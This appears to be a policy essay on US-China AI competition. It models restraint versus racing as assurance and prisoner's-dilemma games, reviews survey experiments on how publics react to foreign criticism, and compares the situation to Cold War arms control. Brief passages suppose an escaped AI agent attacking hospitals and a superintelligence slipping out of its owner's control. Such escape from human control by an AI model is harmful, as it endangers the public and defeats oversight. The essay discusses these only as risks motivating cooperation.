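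Most accusations are weak evidence of whether a government wants an agreement. A government that wants one may criticise its rival to satisfy voters or gain bargaining power, and a government that wants to race may make the same criticism to justify racing. The US chip controls are better evidence of Washington's priorities than any speech, because American companies lost sales. A government also has to give something up to reassure its rival. Xi's repeated statements that AI should stay under human control would be more convincing if China let foreigners check how its developers test their models. American promises would also be more convincing if the United States allowed similar checks.

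Fearon's argument about commitments seems to apply in China as well as in democracies. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) reports survey experiments in which 5,375 Chinese adults disapproved substantially when their government made threats or commitments and did not follow through. They were worried about China's international reputation. This may help explain why China's Commerce Ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in July 2026 without naming any. A vague threat sounds firm but leaves the government free to do little, so it damages later talks less than a specific one would.

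### A model of restraint and racing

A simple game shows when a loss of trust would matter. In the game, each state either restrains its AI development or races, without knowing in advance what the other will do. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other state restrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

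Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both states, and the worst outcome is to show restraint while the other races. If *p* is the probability that the other state will restrain itself, the expected payoffs are:

Restraint = 3*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Racing = 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

If *p* is the probability that the other state will show restraint, restraint has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above 50 percent. A state that estimates *p* at 60 percent expects 1.8 from restraint and 1.6 from racing, so it shows restraint. If an accusation lowers its estimate to 40 percent, it expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Cooperation ends even though neither state's aims have changed and both would still prefer mutual restraint. Game theorists call a situation with these payoffs an assurance game.

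If the payoff for racing against a restrained rival rises from 2 to 4, the expected payoff from racing becomes 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. This is always 1 more than the payoff from restraint, so a state does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, an accusation cannot end cooperation because neither state would have cooperated anyway, and politeness would not change that.

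Even in the assurance game, it takes an informative accusation to move a belief from 60 to 40 percent. Suppose that states planning to race accuse their rivals 90 percent of the time, and that states planning restraint do so 80 percent of the time. A state that starts at 60 percent and then hears an accusation should revise its estimate to:

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 57 percent

The estimate would fall to 40 percent only if racing states were more than twice as likely as other states to make the accusation. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI in Geneva in 2024 and still agreed to the nuclear statement in Lima six months later, so Beijing should learn little from another such complaint. But real officials may not reason so calmly, and an accusation can also contain new evidence about the accused.

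Reassuring statements, like hostile ones, are weak evidence of what a state intends to do. In this assurance game, a state that plans to race gets a payoff of 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races, so it too has reason to promise restraint.

How much trust cooperation requires also depends on how badly a betrayed state would suffer. If restraint against a racing rival yields −2 instead of 0, *p* has to be above 75 percent. If inspections would reveal racing early enough for the betrayed state to catch up and get 0.5, *p* only has to be above 33 percent, so a fall in *p* from 60 to 40 percent would not end cooperation. Verification can therefore protect an agreement from accusations even if it does not make either government trust the other more.

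### Which game the AI rivalry resembles

The incentives to cooperate probably vary by subject. For accidents and terrorism, the rivalry looks like an assurance game, because neither government gains much if an escaped AI agent attacks the other's hospitals or a criminal group uses a model to make a biological weapon. For frontier models and military AI, both governments behave more as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, since each sees a large advantage in being ahead and neither can check what the other is doing.

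In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because even the winner might lose control of the system. The numbers above can illustrate their point. If winning is worth 4 but brings a one-in-three chance of losing control and getting nothing, the expected payoff is about 2.7. That is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the game becomes an assurance game again. A government's choice may thus depend as much on how dangerous it thinks the technology is as on what it thinks of its rival.

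Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took nearly the opposite view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the United States needed a clear lead partly so that it would have room to slow down for safety. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" also implies a very large prize for coming first.

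The United States and China will also face many of these choices more than once, which makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each round has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, for an average of two rounds. If both states keep restraining themselves, each gets 3 per round and can expect a total of 6. A state that cheats gets 4 in that round, but if its rival then races in every later round, it can expect only 1 more, for a total of 5. With these payoffs, restraint can last if the chance of another round is at least one in three and each state can see when the other cheats. It also depends on trust, because a state that expects its rival to cheat anyway has no reason to restrain itself.

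People who think the first country to build superintelligence will dominate permanently do not expect another round of competition. That belief, more than any particular accusation, may be the greatest obstacle to restraint in frontier AI development.

### How Chinese citizens respond to American criticism

Experiments can at least test whether foreign criticism changes public opinion. In *Citizens and Condemnation*, Gruffydd-Jones (2018) surveyed 1,200 Chinese internet users, randomly divided into three groups. The control group read nothing. The second group read that an American spokeswoman had criticised the state of women's rights in China and said the government must improve them. The third read the same words from a spokeswoman for the African Union.

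The American criticism backfired. Compared with the control group, people who read it were about 6.6 percentage points less likely to think that women's rights were not good enough, and about 7.7 points less likely to be willing to sign a petition for improvements. Criticism from the African Union had no effect. The backlash was stronger among people who were prouder of their country.

The backlash also disappeared when people read that the American spokeswoman blamed the Chinese government and not the Chinese people. This suggests that American officials should name the ministry or company responsible instead of accusing "China". But this evidence is weaker, because Gruffydd-Jones added the sentence at the end of the survey and asked the same people the same question again, which may have affected their answers.

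*Who Reads Criticism Matters* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) describes a later experiment that suggests the backlash is less automatic. In June 2021, 1,163 Chinese internet users chose which of three articles they would like to read: one about American criticism of China's response to COVID-19, one about vaccinations for foreign students and one about monster films. They were then randomly given either the criticism or the film article, regardless of their choice.

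About a third of participants chose to read the criticism, and it had almost no effect on them. Among the others, who tended to be more nationalist, reading it raised satisfaction with the central government by 3 percentage points and with local government by 4.8 points. It barely changed their opinion of China's COVID-19 policies. But it made them 5 to 6 points more willing to support independent inquiries into the government's early response, the kind of scrutiny the criticism was meant to encourage. Some may have expected an inquiry to clear China's name.

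If these results apply to AI, the Chinese government can influence the size of the backlash. American criticism raises support for the government most when it reaches people who were not looking for it, and state media can show it to them. The 2018 study found that the party newspaper People's Daily reported at least 228 instances of foreign human rights pressure between 1979 and 2011. The newspaper mainly reported criticism from the United States, especially when relations were tense. Chinese state media now give American charges about AI a good deal of coverage, along with Beijing's replies.

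Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found a similar pattern among governments. In a summary for Public Seminar, Terman writes that criticism between allies is more credible and effective, while criticism of rivals is common but often provokes defiance. Terman's evidence combines data on many countries, survey experiments and a case study of Iran. Terman and Erik Voeten also studied the UN's Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on each other's human rights records, and found that governments were more willing to accept recommendations from their strategic partners.

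On this evidence, Brazil or Pakistan might have more success than the United States in asking China for better AI safeguards, and Britain or Japan might have more success than China in asking the United States. But a friendlier critic may also fail, since the African Union's criticism avoided a backlash but persuaded no one.

None of this research measured diplomacy on AI. The Chinese respondents were better educated and more urban than the country as a whole, and they answered immediately after reading a short text. A shift of a few percentage points in public opinion would not stop Xi from signing an agreement he wanted. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that public American criticism puts little popular pressure on Beijing to change and may slightly help it at home.

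Beijing's criticism of the United States may have unintended effects too. Gruffydd-Jones (2025), in *Call Me By Your Name*, found that Chinese propaganda about American racism helped the Chinese government but also increased support for minority rights within China. Similarly, if state media keep telling Chinese readers that American AI agents are out of control, some may start to ask how well Chinese companies control theirs.

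### How Americans respond to talk of a race

The experiment closest to the AI dispute dates from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults, as described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All of them read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. Another group also read a nationalist message that America must stay ahead, which quoted an official who thought China was on the way to winning. The other two groups both read the same warning that a race could cause catastrophic accidents, followed by a quotation from either Elon Musk, who mentioned a third world war, or the physicist Stephen Hawking, who also spoke of using AI for good.

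Each group had about 500 people. The table shows how many agreed with two statements, based on the results in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

| Message | Invest more in military AI | Work hard to cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 46% |
| Warning, with Musk | 46% | 50% |
| Warning, with Hawking | 50% | 51% |

The warning with Musk's quotation lowered average agreement with military investment from about 0.61 to 0.45, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Zhang and Dafoe reported this as a 27 percent reduction, which makes the effect sound much larger than it was. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points, although the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20 percent. The same warning with Hawking's quotation had no clear effect, so the result may have depended on Musk or on the mention of a world war.

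The nationalist message had no clear effect on either question. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment could easily have missed a real change. In groups of this size, a difference of less than about six points can be due to chance. The control group had also read about an arms race, which may have hidden some of the effect. An accusation of theft or repression might also have made people angrier than this message, which was about Chinese progress.

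Recent polls suggest that American voters leave their leaders some room to compromise. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 36 percent thought China was ahead in developing AI and 12 percent thought the United States was, though CAISI's tests of Chinese models suggest that the United States leads. Even so, only 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead (54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats).

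*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on an April poll of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. The poll was about domestic rules, and the same voters might be less willing to accept limits in an agreement that relied on China to keep its word.

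Chinese countercharges may also influence Americans. Chow and Levin, in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, tested "whataboutism", the practice of answering criticism by accusing the critic of similar faults. In their survey experiments, it reduced Americans' approval of the US government's position and support for punishing the other country. Beijing uses whataboutism when it replies that American companies also distil models and that the National Security Agency also spied, so these replies may make sanctions less popular.

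### Does talk of a race feed the race?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. People who believe they are in a race may skip safety work and treat rivals as enemies, and their rivals may then start racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build superintelligence, and that American claims to the contrary could become self-fulfilling.

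American companies have had an obvious interest in such claims. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected examples, including Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing. A photographer captured the notes, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In January 2025 the chief executive of Scale AI, which sells AI training data, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

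These examples are not evidence that the companies' argument worked. The Biden administration rejected it in 2021 and ordered stronger enforcement of competition law. In 2025, the Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws, even though its supporters had warned about losing to China. Rhetoric about a race with China has probably had more influence on export controls and military spending, where fewer powerful groups opposed it.

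*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University in Britain, examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI, published between 1988 and 2022 and written mostly by officers, defence engineers and academics. Ninety of them mention the United States, and the word for it appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. The writers generally admired American military AI and worried that China would fall further behind.

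Interest rose sharply after 2015, which the study links to a Pentagon strategy for keeping its technological lead, to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go, and to two White House reports on AI in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA National Defence University wrote that year, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". This is the belief that makes a rivalry most like a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that thinks it has only one chance will not risk holding back.

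The study supports Jervis's account of a spiral, but offers less support for the idea that accusations drive the spiral. American technology and planning alarmed these authors, and their interest was already growing before the first Trump administration began to call China an irresponsible AI power. The sample is limited because the researchers selected articles with the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which favours enthusiasts, and could not see classified documents. A few authors did urge caution, including two who warned that rushing to adopt AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the Chinese military.

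The study also concludes, more hopefully, that Chinese strategists might copy good American safety rules because they watch American practice so closely. This is plausible, since China's 2017 AI plan resembled the White House plans of the year before. But the United States would need rules that China considered worth copying, and it is not obvious that "any lawful use" is one.

People who defend talk of a race reply that the competition is real. China wants to lead the world in AI and its army is buying the technology, and neither would change if Americans stopped talking about a race. This is a strong reply to the claim that rhetoric created the rivalry, but a weaker one to the claim that rhetoric makes it more dangerous, since two governments can compete in AI without telling their citizens that coming second would be a catastrophe.

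### Arms control after the "evil empire"

American and Soviet leaders were far ruder to each other in the early 1980s than Trump and Xi have been. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and Soviet media compared Reagan to Hitler. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Reagan called the attack a "crime against humanity". Yet in December 1987 the two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

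The order of events suggests that actions mattered more than insults. Soviet negotiators stayed in the missile talks after the "evil empire" speech and walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in West Germany. Even then, some practical cooperation continued. In July 1984 the two governments agreed to improve the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which they had set up in 1963 after messages took hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline settled none of their disputes, as Dong notes in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, but it gave leaders time to check facts. The US-China incident channel is a similarly modest arrangement.

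The INF Treaty needed much more than a hotline did. Reagan softened his tone from January 1984, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wanted to reduce military spending. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that Gorbachev won American trust through costly signals of the kind Fearon described. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and Gorbachev accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

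Harsh rhetoric did not prevent a major agreement four years later, but the leaders had largely abandoned such language by the time they signed. The intervening years were also dangerous. During a NATO exercise in November 1983, some Soviet forces went on alert, and historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. We cannot tell from one case how much sooner the treaty might have come with less hostility.

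The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers destroy them, but a developer can copy a model's parameters in hours and hide the copy on an ordinary disk. Xi has less reason than Gorbachev had to make large concessions first, because China is catching up in AI, while Gorbachev had a failing economy and wanted relief from an arms race.

One American accusation from that period led to a correction. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and accused it of breaking the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Soviet officials denied this for years, but in 1989 they admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The accusation concerned a single building that satellites could photograph and a treaty that both governments had signed. Few of the accusations about AI involve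 either something so easy to observe or a rule that both governments have agreed to.
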